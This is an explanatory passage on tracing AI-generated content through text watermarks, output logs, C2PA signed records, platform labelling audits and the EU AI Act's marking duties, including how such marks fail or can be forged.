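A stronger defence is to hide a cryptographic signature in the text. Ordinary false-positive rates apply to text by people who know nothing about the key, but a forger may have studied thousands of marked texts. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) offers a guarantee that even such a forger, with realistic computing power, cannot produce a text that passes the check unless it closely resembles one of the marked texts they have seen.

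The method divides the text into blocks. After the model writes a block, software computes a digest, a short code for testing whether another block is close to the original, then signs it and hides the result in the word choices of the next block. To check a text, a detector extracts the signature from each block and checks it against the previous block. Earlier designs signed the exact wording, so changing a single character could invalidate the signature. In one version of the new method, anyone can run the check without gaining the ability to sign.

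The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **Standard cryptography.** Attackers must be unable to forge ordinary digital signatures or find two inputs with the same digest.
- **A way to hide the signature.** The version with a secret checking key depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called learning parity with noise, which involves finding a hidden pattern in partly corrupted data. The public version treats a hash function as perfectly random and tolerates a smaller share of changes.
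- **Enough entropy.** As with other text watermarks, code and short answers remain difficult. Low entropy can make a mark unreadable, but it does not weaken the protection against forgery.
- **Edits by substitution.** The method tolerates replacing some of a block's content. Adding or deleting a word shifts the rest of the block and can break the match, and a thorough paraphrase changes too much.

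The guarantee also excludes the final block, because no text follows it to hold its signature. These results are mathematical proofs, not detection rates measured on a working language model, so the practical drawbacks remain unknown.

Even with this method, a text with an added "not" could pass the check because it is still close to what the model wrote. Lin and colleagues address this with a version that can reconstruct the original wording from an edited copy, so an investigator could see what the model wrote and what someone changed. This is more useful for accountability than knowing only that the text is marked.

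### Searching the provider's records

If paraphrasing removes a watermark, a company that keeps a log of its model's outputs may still be able to identify the text. Paraphrasing keeps most of a text's meaning, so the company could search the log for an output with a similar meaning, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. It would represent the meaning of each output as a list of numbers, do the same for the disputed text and look for close matches. A log also works for computer code, where watermarks work poorly because the model has few choices about what to write next.

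The storage itself may be affordable for a large company. If a service produced a billion responses a day, each about 300 words or 2 kilobytes long, the text would take up 2 terabytes a day, or 730 terabytes a year. If each response's list contained 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes, the lists would take up twice as much space as the text.

Coincidental matches are a harder problem. After a year, the company would compare each disputed text with 365 billion responses. If every comparison had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match, a human-written text would still have a 31% chance of matching at least one response. Short answers to common questions would match far more often. The company could require a closer match, but would then miss more paraphrases.

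Loss of privacy may be the greatest drawback. Nobody knows in advance which response will lead to a dispute, so the log has to include medical advice, private letters and confidential business documents, and keep them for as long as a dispute might arise. A leak would expose all of this, and an open search service would let strangers test whether a particular document had passed through the system.

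Storing digests instead of full texts would reduce the risk, but an ordinary digest changes completely when a single word changes. Lin and colleagues present digests that tolerate substitutions, but they also show that anyone who has such a digest and a near copy of the text can reconstruct the original.

A log also allows a kind of forgery. A user could ask a model to repeat a defamatory paragraph, and the log would correctly record that the system had returned it. To expose this, the company would have to store prompts as well as responses, which makes the privacy problem worse.

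Records can also strengthen a watermark. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) describes a system in which the issuer of an image controls both the watermark key and a registry of authorised versions. Copying the watermark to another picture does not create an authorised version, because the issuer has to approve each entry in the registry. This protects against outsiders, but everyone has to trust the issuer to keep the registry honestly.

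### Outputs that never had a mark

People can avoid a watermark without having to remove one by using an open-weight model and leaving out the marking step, often with little loss of quality. Such a model can also rewrite marked text from a closed model without adding a new mark, and Zhang and colleagues' attack needed only a model much weaker than the closed one.

An open-weight model could carry another company's mark by accident if its developers trained it on marked text. Carmona and colleagues tested this by training copies of OPT and Mistral on 10,000 marked texts. With the one-token green list, the detector found the mark in 57% of the OPT copy's texts and 83% of the Mistral copy's. With SynthID-Text, it found the mark in only 5% and 9%, so companies that use SynthID-Text are much less likely to be blamed by accident for another model's text.

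Willison (2024) argued against watermarking because it was ineffective and bad for business while rivals offered capable models without it, citing a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a competitor did not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all since adopted text watermarks, which weakens the commercial argument, but a determined user can still switch to an unmarked model.

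Even a provider that marks its outputs may be unable to identify some of them. OpenAI warns that its checking tool may find nothing in content that its own systems produced. The content may be older than the marks, come from a product that does not support them, or have lost them through later editing.

These gaps compound. If 80% of the AI-written essays at a university came from systems that watermark their output, students reworded a quarter of those enough to evade detection, and the detector caught 57% of the rest, it would find about 34% of all the AI-written essays. The students it caught would mostly be those who had not tried to hide their use of AI.

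A provider might also claim to mark its outputs but fail to do so. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect a watermark in Claude's outputs without the key. Desyatirikov asked models to write a number and then choose one of four words, because a watermark should make the choice depend partly on the preceding digits. None of the first ten versions of the test found a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, whose outputs Anthropic says it marks.

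In a redesigned test, Fable's choices varied with the digits by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the result inconclusive under Desyatirikov's own rules. An unmarked open-weight model also varied by 0.59 in a similar test. But after Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. All this work could not settle whether a declared watermark was present, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a provider had secretly left one out.

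## Signed provenance records and their adoption

Anyone can check signed metadata with free software, whereas checking for a company's watermark usually requires that company's detector. Signed metadata can also hold far more information than a watermark, including the date of an image, the tool that produced it and the edits that followed.

C2PA's standard works best for images, audio and video. Text can carry a C2PA record only inside a format that supports metadata, such as a PDF or an Office document, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. A paragraph copied out of a signed PDF no longer carries the record.

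### One image from creation to publication

Suppose a designer uses an AI tool to make a picture of a flooded street, brightens it in an editing program and sends it to a news site. If both programs support C2PA, they build up the record in stages:

1. The AI tool writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One describes the picture as newly created and has a field, "digitalSourceType", which identifies it as the product of a trained AI model.
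2. The tool computes a hash of the image data and adds it to the record, which ties the record to that one file.
3. The tool combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. C2PA calls the complete signed record a manifest.
4. The tool attaches a certificate that identifies the holder of the key. It can also add a signed timestamp from an outside service that works like a notary.
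5. The designer opens the picture in the editing program, which checks the first record. After the designer brightens the picture, the program writes a second record with a new hash, its own signature and a description of the change. It keeps the first record and lists the original picture as an "ingredient".

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into one of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible numbers. Changing a single pixel of a picture produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

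A reader of the news site can open the picture in a checking tool that C2PA calls a validator. The validator recomputes the hash from the file and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. According to C2PA, these authorities issue signing certificates only to products that have passed a conformance and security evaluation.

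The official list is fairly new. C2PA froze an earlier, temporary list on 1 January 2026, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. The public Verify tool still used the temporary list after that date, so its results could differ from those of a validator that used the new one.

The reader cannot repeat all these checks on the original picture, because the published file normally contains only the brightened version. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing program stores the result of its own check instead. The reader therefore has to trust the editing program about everything that happened before the edit.

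### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the reader knows whose key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record or the protected image data since. This is stronger evidence than a watermark score in one respect, because an ordinary photograph will not have OpenAI's signature by chance, however many pictures someone checks. Wrong attributions come from stolen keys, faulty products and false statements, and none of these has a predictable error rate.

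C2PA's explainer claims only that signed information is intact and comes from a trusted signer. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) credits the standard with also assuring that the information is accurate, but a signature does not make it true. A camera can sign an accurate record of taking a photograph even if the scene was staged or the photograph shows a screen displaying an AI-generated picture.

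The record can also be incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the designer had cropped a person out of the flood picture in a program without C2PA support, the first record would no longer match the file. The designer could then sign the cropped picture in a program that does support C2PA. According to C2PA's explainer, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, even though the record doesn't mention it.

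Accountability also depends on who the signer is. The signatures on the flood picture would identify the AI company and the maker of the editing program, but not the designer. C2PA's core standard does not cover people's identities, although extensions to it do. Google designed the certificates on its Pixel 10 phones so that nobody can connect a signed photograph to the person who took it or to that person's other photographs (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). This protects both witnesses to police violence and people who stage hoaxes.

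An organisation that signs under its own name accepts some responsibility. The British government began a trial of signing its own material in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. A valid signature would let people confirm that a video came from the government, whether or not they believed what a minister said in it.

An unsigned file could come from an AI, a person or both. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, because adding a record is optional. Most files still have no record, so its absence is very weak evidence about where a file came from.

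### How records disappear

The simplest way to defeat signed metadata is to delete it. C2PA's security guidance states that the standard offers no protection against the complete removal of a record. A screenshot or an ordinary re-save can also remove the record accidentally. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata, as did cropping.

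A record can also survive but stop matching its file. If a website recompresses the flood picture, the image may look identical, but its data, and therefore its hash, will be different. A validator will then report that the file has changed, but the hash does not show whether someone replaced a face or the website only recompressed the image.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that signed metadata can deter people from removing it only if platforms treat a missing record as suspicious. For that to be fair, ordinary photographs would need records too. Young and colleagues raise the case of people who film human rights abuses without a device that signs recordings. A rule against unsigned media would make it easier to dismiss their evidence, while a determined forger could look for a device that would sign a fake.

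### A camera that signed a picture it never took

In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an image that it had played no meaningful part in capturing. Nikon had released firmware for the Z6 III on 27 August that added C2PA signatures for customers who registered for the service. The camera also had a multiple-exposure mode that could combine a stored image with a new shot. Horshack took a raw image file from a second Z6 III that didn't have the signing feature, loaded it into the first camera and used this mode to produce a signed photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) pointed out that he had not broken the cryptography.

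His first signed image was a photo of a screenshot. He then wrote software to convert any digital picture into Nikon's raw format, used it on an AI-generated image of a pug flying a passenger jet, and got the camera to sign the result. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduced an email to customers in which Nikon said it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that customers could no longer use the records on their existing pictures as proof of origin.

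Genuine and false pictures carried equally valid signatures, so there was no way to invalidate only the fakes, and photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their proof. Timestamps would not have helped. They let a validator accept an old signature if the certificate was valid when the camera made it, which is useful for genuine pictures after a certificate expires. But Horshack's camera had a valid certificate when it signed the pug picture.

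Revocation also works only if validators check for it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. Months later, they ran an AI image signed by a Z6 III through two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's Inspect tool marked the signature as valid, and Verifieddit marked it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

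C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Under its rules, a validator that runs the check has to query an online service about a particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting validators download lists of all revoked certificates instead, because this reveals much less about the person checking.

The team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, also found other weaknesses:

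- An attacker can replace a record's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- The standard allows a file to have unprotected sections so that people can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in such a section. The researchers inserted a false location, and a certified validator displayed it without a warning.
- Some records stop working when certificates expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires election records to last 22 months. A timestamp can prevent this, but C2PA makes timestamps optional.

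Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They also dispute the value of C2PA's certification programme, which they say relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine how products work. C2PA describes the programme as a strict technical and security evaluation. The disagreement may partly reflect timing, since Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of the programme and version 2.2 of the standard. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporated some of their suggestions, and Young and colleagues report that it introduced security levels for signing certificates. But Golaszewski and colleagues say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

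These flaws matter more for some claims than for others. A false time or location can make a real photograph look like evidence of an event it does not show. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a picture came from OpenAI's image tool. To forge that attribution, an attacker would still need a signing key or a way to make OpenAI's software sign the wrong file.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

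A picture can have a valid signature and a working watermark that point to different origins. Suppose the designer screenshots the AI-generated flood picture, which removes its signed record but leaves the watermark in the pixels. The designer then edits the screenshot and exports it with a new signed record that mentions only the edits. The signature is valid because nobody has altered the new record, but the watermark still indicates that AI made the picture.

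Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) created such files on purpose in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and added a 256-bit watermark made by Meta. They made one set with an accurate record that identified the AI model, and another with a misleading record that named an imaginary photo editor, described the picture as edited and left out the field for AI origin. C2PA's rules do not require a signer to fill in that field.

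When the researchers submitted one picture with each record to the Content Credentials Verify website, it labelled the first as AI-generated and the second as edited by a human. The website did not check for the watermark. It showed a warning that the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They argue that an attacker could avoid the warning by putting an AI image through a trusted program such as Photoshop. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

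Comparing the two marks exposed the contradiction every time. The researchers made 2,000 misleading files, 1,500 of which they first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. They counted a watermark as present if the decoder read at least 75% of its bits correctly, and the lowest score among the altered pictures was 90%. A picture without the watermark would match about 128 of the 256 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold of 192 bits is eight standard deviations above the average. The chance of such a picture reaching it is below one in 100 trillion.

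This perfect score was easier to achieve because the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which one to look for. An investigator with a picture from an unknown source might have to try several companies' detectors. Comparing the marks doesn't help if an attacker has removed the watermark.

The possible combinations support different conclusions:

| Signed record | AI watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
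|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | Origin unknown |
| None | Found | An AI tool probably made or changed the picture, but its history is missing |
| Valid, mentions AI | Found | The two marks agree |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The record may be false or incomplete |
| Valid | Not found | The record is the only evidence from a mark |

A watermark and a signed record can contradict each other without any fraud. A photographer might have used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a real picture, then lost the record of that edit. Young and colleagues describe a deliberate version, which they call a reversal attack, in which someone makes a trivial AI edit to an authentic photograph so that a poorly designed checking tool will label the whole picture as AI-generated. If platforms always trusted the watermark over the signed record, this attack would be an easy way to discredit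 real photographs.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats disagreement between marks as a reason to investigate, which seems better than automatically trusting either mark. Even a misleading signed record can be useful, because it identifies the product or organisation that signed it. An investigator then has someone to ask why the record doesn't mention AI.

Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the two marks in this way. OpenAI's public checking tool, released in May 2026, looks for both but covers only OpenAI content. The developer version reports each result separately. OpenAI's sample response shows a trusted OpenAI signature but no SynthID watermark. Whoever receives such a result has to know that the missing watermark does not contradict the signature.

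### Recovering a lost record

C2PA's remedy for missing metadata is a second copy of the record, kept online. The AI tool hides an identification number in the image as a watermark and stores the signed record in a database under that number. If someone uploads a screenshot, a detector can read the number and retrieve the record. A 64-bit identifier could distinguish 18 quintillion files and would take up less than half of SynthID's 136-bit payload.

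Another method uses a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a picture's general appearance. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes little or not at all when someone compresses or resizes the picture. The provider stores fingerprints of its pictures and later searches them for a match. This method doesn't alter the picture, so an attacker has nothing to strip out. However, different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and attackers can create such matches deliberately. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review any match.

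To find out how far each method can be trusted, the Microsoft team considered pictures made and signed on secure servers, with a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. They identified 60 combinations of results that errors and attacks could produce. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file still has its valid record and the hash matches, or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file.

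The second situation covers less than it appears to. If a website deletes only the metadata, the hash of the image data will still match and the recovery will be fully convincing. A screenshot or newly compressed copy has different data, so its hash won't match even if the watermark leads to the right record. But people most need a watermark to recover the record in these cases.

The hash needs to match because an attacker might copy a watermark from a genuine news photograph onto a fake one, and the detector would then retrieve the real photograph's record. The software cannot distinguish the fake from an innocent screenshot, since both have a readable watermark and the wrong hash. A person could often tell them apart by comparing the picture with a thumbnail stored in the record.

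Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to specialists. This would prevent some false accusations, but a member of the public who checked a screenshot of an AI-generated picture might learn nothing, even if the provider's database contained a record of the picture. Showing the recovered record with a clear warning would be more useful in such cases, if people understood the warning.

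Someone also has to keep the database searchable for as long as people may question the pictures. Young and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to run such databases, or whether there should be one central collection or many separate ones.

### Which AI tools, cameras and editors sign files

Several large AI companies now sign at least some of what their systems produce. OpenAI has added Content Credentials to images since 2024. In May 2026, it became a certified C2PA signer and also added SynthID watermarks. An image from ChatGPT can therefore have both a detailed signed history and a watermark that is more likely to survive a screenshot.

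Google began adding signed records to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in the Gemini app, its advertising tools and its service for developers, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Gemini has also been able to check C2PA records since May 2026, and Google planned to add the same check to Google Search and Chrome.

Anthropic attaches Content Credentials when Claude creates certain file types, such as PNG and JPEG, and offers a free public tool for checking the credentials. Like Claude's text watermark, a credential shows only that Claude processed the content, so a human artist's drawing could carry one if Claude converted the file to another format.

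A company may add signed records to the output of some of its products but not others. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that the consumer version of OpenAI's Sora video generator added a signed record, but the developer version did not. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet images and videos from its Meta AI website appeared to have no Content Credentials when Indicator tested them. Smaller developers were further behind. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 18% of AI image generators had adopted labelling standards like C2PA, while 38% had adequate watermarks.

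Camera makers use signatures to identify real photographs rather than AI-generated images. Young and colleagues list models from Canon, Leica and Nikon that support C2PA, and Sony has added it to both still and video cameras. Google brought the feature to a mass-market phone with the Pixel 10, which signs every picture taken with its built-in camera app. In May 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported that Google would extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks.

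A signature from a phone or camera is hard to secure because the owner has physical access to the device and can try to extract its key or feed it a false image. Young and colleagues consider high confidence impossible for ordinary offline devices, and recommend a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that isolates keys and sensitive operations. The Pixel's camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA had defined by September 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues were still able to change the location in a Pixel photograph, because the signature did not cover it.

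Editing programs connect these two groups. Adobe Photoshop and Google Photos support Content Credentials, so a photographer can keep a signed history from the camera to the finished picture, though one program without support can interrupt it. Nemecek and colleagues propose a stronger rule that would require editing software to check for existing AI watermarks before signing a file. This would catch the flood picture after its screenshot, but only if the program could read the relevant company's watermark.

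Membership figures are weak evidence that signed provenance records work in practice. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members, but an organisation can join without signing a single file or displaying anyone else's records. A better test is to send a file with a known record through a service and check what remains of the record afterwards.

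### What social platforms do with the records

Social platforms promised to label AI content well before they had reliable systems for doing so. In 2024 Adobe announced that TikTok would label uploaded AI content that had Content Credentials, and that Meta had joined C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn and Google also announced plans to use the credentials.

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file had a signed record identifying it as AI-generated, and uploaded it to eight platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

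A test with one video can't show how often a platform labels AI content. But the record disappeared on every platform, which suggests that the platforms routinely discarded it when processing uploads. The test was also harder on Meta and Pinterest, because they had promised to label AI images but had not said the same about video.

Indicator ran a larger audit that month, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled videos made with its built-in generator but no other AI videos.

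A second audit used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Test | Material | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | One Sora video on eight platforms | Signed record still available | None of eight |
| The Washington Post | The same uploads | Disclosure to viewers | One of eight |
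| Indicator, first audit | 516 posts on five platforms | AI label | 169 posts, or 33% |
| Indicator, second audit | More than 200 AI images and videos | AI label | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third |
| Indicator, second audit | 105 AI images on Instagram | AI label | 15 images, or 14% |

The two organisations measured different things. A platform may read a picture's signed record, add its own label and then delete the record. Viewers would see that the picture came from AI, but an investigator who downloaded it would have no signature to check. Viewers may also see no label even when a platform reads the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

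Indicator chose its own test material, so its percentages don't measure the share of all AI content on each platform that has a label. They are still strong evidence of failure, because the testers used well-known AI tools and didn't try to hide anything. Results varied by tool, platform and upload device. If a platform misses most uploads from people who aren't hiding anything, it will probably do worse when people deliberately remove the marks.

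The audits also show that C2PA membership is a poor predictor of how well a platform labels posts. The owners of Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube all sit on C2PA's steering committee, yet LinkedIn labelled almost five times as large a share of its test posts as Instagram did. Instagram may have missed some posts because Meta's own image generator apparently attached no signed record for the platform to read. Meta would still be responsible for those missing labels, since it controls both services.

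Platforms have announced further changes since the first audit. In May 2026 YouTube said it would automatically label videos with significant AI use and move the labels to more visible places, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Creators can dispute most of these labels, but not those based on C2PA metadata showing that AI made the entire video. In July The News International reported that TikTok was joining C2PA's steering committee. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* said Instagram would soon support C2PA labels. These announcements resemble the promises of 2024, and new uploads of marked files would show whether the companies have followed through.

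YouTube's rules also leave a gap for videos that mix real and AI footage. YouTube says that Content Credentials trigger a disclosure when they indicate that the entire video is AI-generated. If someone inserts ten seconds of AI footage into a real interview, a label may depend on the creator disclosing it or YouTube detecting it, even though the deception could be more serious than in an obvious fantasy clip.

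A platform may base an AI label on unsigned metadata. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining IPTC metadata*, reports that Google and Meta also read unsigned fields from an older standard for captions, credits and rights. These fields are convenient because many image programs already support them, but anyone with ordinary software could remove an AI declaration or add a false one to a real photograph. Young and colleagues therefore want platforms to distinguish secure records from insecure ones.

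### What viewers make of the labels

Visible labels that identify content as AI-generated can be effective at informing people that it is fake, according to research by Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, cited by The Washington Post. Some platforms' labels may not have the same effect. The YouTube disclosure that the Post found called the clip "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI.

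Few people seem likely to look for the evidence themselves. By May 2026, people had used Google's verification feature in the Gemini app 50 million times, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Google had by then watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, or about 2,000 for every check. The comparison is rough, since many of those items may never have reached the public and people could also check unmarked files. Still, it suggests that a label in the feed will reach far more viewers than a separate checking tool.

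The word "authentic" can mislead people when it describes signed records. C2PA's explainer defines authenticity as a set of facts that someone can verify as free from tampering, but in ordinary speech an authentic photograph shows something that really happened. The explainer recommends a badge to tell users that a file and its history are "authentic and intact", which a viewer could reasonably take as confirmation that the scene really happened. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material for the standard has sometimes encouraged this kind of overconfidence.

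A simple "AI" label creates the opposite risk: viewers may dismiss a whole picture because of a minor edit, even when the signed record describes that edit accurately. A reversal attack exploits this risk. Young and colleagues propose showing where the edit was made, alongside a thumbnail of the original, so that people can judge whether it changes the meaning. Viewers could then tell a removed speck of dust from a replaced face, even if both records contained the same statement about AI use.

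That much detail would be hard to fit into a fast-moving feed. Platforms display the records in very different ways, and Young and colleagues call for common designs based on user research. Their own proposals come from working through possible attacks, and they left tests with viewers to later studies. It is still uncertain how many people would open the extra information or interpret it correctly.

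## What the law requires of providers, deployers and platforms

In the European Union, marking AI content became mandatory on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. Providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, must make sure that machines can detect what those systems generate. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain kinds of AI-written text. Platforms that only carry other people's posts have no duties under the article.

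### Duties, dates and fines

Three parts of Article 50 matter for tracing outputs:

- Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.
- Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, and to make them detectable as AI output.
- Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

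Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The picture of a flooded street would count if it showed a real street during a flood that never happened.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before these duties began. It gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explained. Deployers got no extension. Content already public before 2 August needs no mark or label, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

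According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider that fails to mark its outputs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom and what the article covers. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In one example, a student uses AI to write homework. This is personal use, so the Act doesn't require the student to disclose it, but the chatbot's provider must still mark the text. A teacher may therefore have a watermark to look for.

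Source code needs no mark because a computer interprets it, and the exemption can extend to comments in the code. Watermarks work poorly in code, so exempting it loses little evidence in practice. Short outputs such as single words and image captions are also exempt, as are systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

Article 50 has no general exemption for free software, but it covers AI systems, not the models inside them. The European Commission encourages but does not require companies that release only a model to build in marking. A business that turns the model into a chatbot and offers it in the EU becomes a provider and must mark the output. The rule is therefore easier to apply to commercial services that use open-weight models than to a person who downloads one and runs it privately.

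### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but doesn't name a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures that six independent experts developed from these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but an organisation that signs a section must accept all of that section. In the code, "will" indicates a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" indicate optional ones.

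| Subject | Mandatory for providers that sign | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark | Naming the AI system, the provider and the time of creation |
| Free text of more than 200 tokens | A watermark | Logging |
| Existing marks | Keeping metadata on files that users submit, where feasible | Keeping metadata on platforms that the signatory runs |
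| Detection | A detector for every kind of mark used | Tools that look for AI origin without a mark |

Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single technique meets all four legal requirements, so most media need two layers. Free text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. A provider can replace the two layers with another technique if it proves to the authorities that the other technique works at least as well.

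The mandatory metadata only has to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The signing certificate or the provider's detector may also reveal whose system was used, but the Code only encourages providers to name the system. This fits the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to help people distinguish AI content from other content, with attribution to a particular system largely a by-product.

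The 200-token threshold is about 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose it because they believe current techniques achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, the detector missed most marked texts of that length. A company's own watermark may perform better, but the Code does not require it to. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, but the Code doesn't set a maximum false positive rate or a minimum detection rate.

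The requirements for robustness sound stricter, but they apply only as far as is technically feasible. Marks should survive ordinary processing, including screenshots, compression, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. Since paraphrasing can badly weaken a text watermark, much depends on how authorities interpret feasibility. The Commission's guidelines do not oblige providers to adopt methods that are still experimental, which probably excuses them for now from using the unforgeable watermarks that Lin and colleagues designed.

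Signatories test their own systems. They can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they can choose whether to involve independent experts. If the authorities make a reasoned request, signatories must give them their documentation and access to their marking and detection tools. Authorities with the necessary staff and expertise can therefore examine a deployed watermark in ways that outside researchers currently cannot.

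Logging and fingerprinting are optional, and neither is sufficient alone. A signatory that logs text for this purpose must log only outputs, give users control over what it keeps, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. The Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts. These limits protect privacy, but they also remove the evidence that would show that a user dictated a defamatory paragraph for the model to repeat. A provider could follow every mandatory measure and still have no record connecting a harmful text to an account.

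### Keeping and checking the marks

The duty to keep existing marks applies when someone submits a file to a signatory's AI system. If the designer of the flood picture uploaded the signed original to a signatory's AI editor, the signatory would have to keep the signed record where feasible. The measure concerns metadata, so it does not require the signatory to preserve another company's watermark. It also has no effect once a screenshot has removed the record.

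Signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, usually in their terms of service. Providers of open-source systems only have to recommend in their documentation that people leave the marks alone. No signatory may sell or promote a tool whose purpose is to circumvent marks.

Every signatory must also offer a free detection tool, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. The general public must have access to the tool if they may see the content. Providers may restrict detectors for watermarks in free text to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and authorities, because a weak result could mislead others.

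Some of the detector rules address problems that arise years after an output is made. A replacement detector must still recognise marks from earlier versions. A company that shuts down its detector without replacing it must hand it to the authorities. Anyone who checks an item can request a signed report, with a timestamp and a hash of the content, that could later prove what the detector found.

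Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make it easier to find the right company's detector. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, mark content with a public "signpost" that identifies which detector to use, build a shared tool, or find a comparable solution. A signpost would also reduce the false positives that come from checking one text against many keys.

### When a system's own statement counts

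A chatbot can satisfy Article 50(1) by telling people that it is an AI. The European Commission's examples are a chatbot that says this at the start of a conversation and a voice assistant that identifies itself at the start of a session. The system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks. These disclosures require no self-recognition, because the provider can put the statement in the interface or the system prompt. A watermark would not be enough for this purpose, because a person in the conversation could not perceive it.

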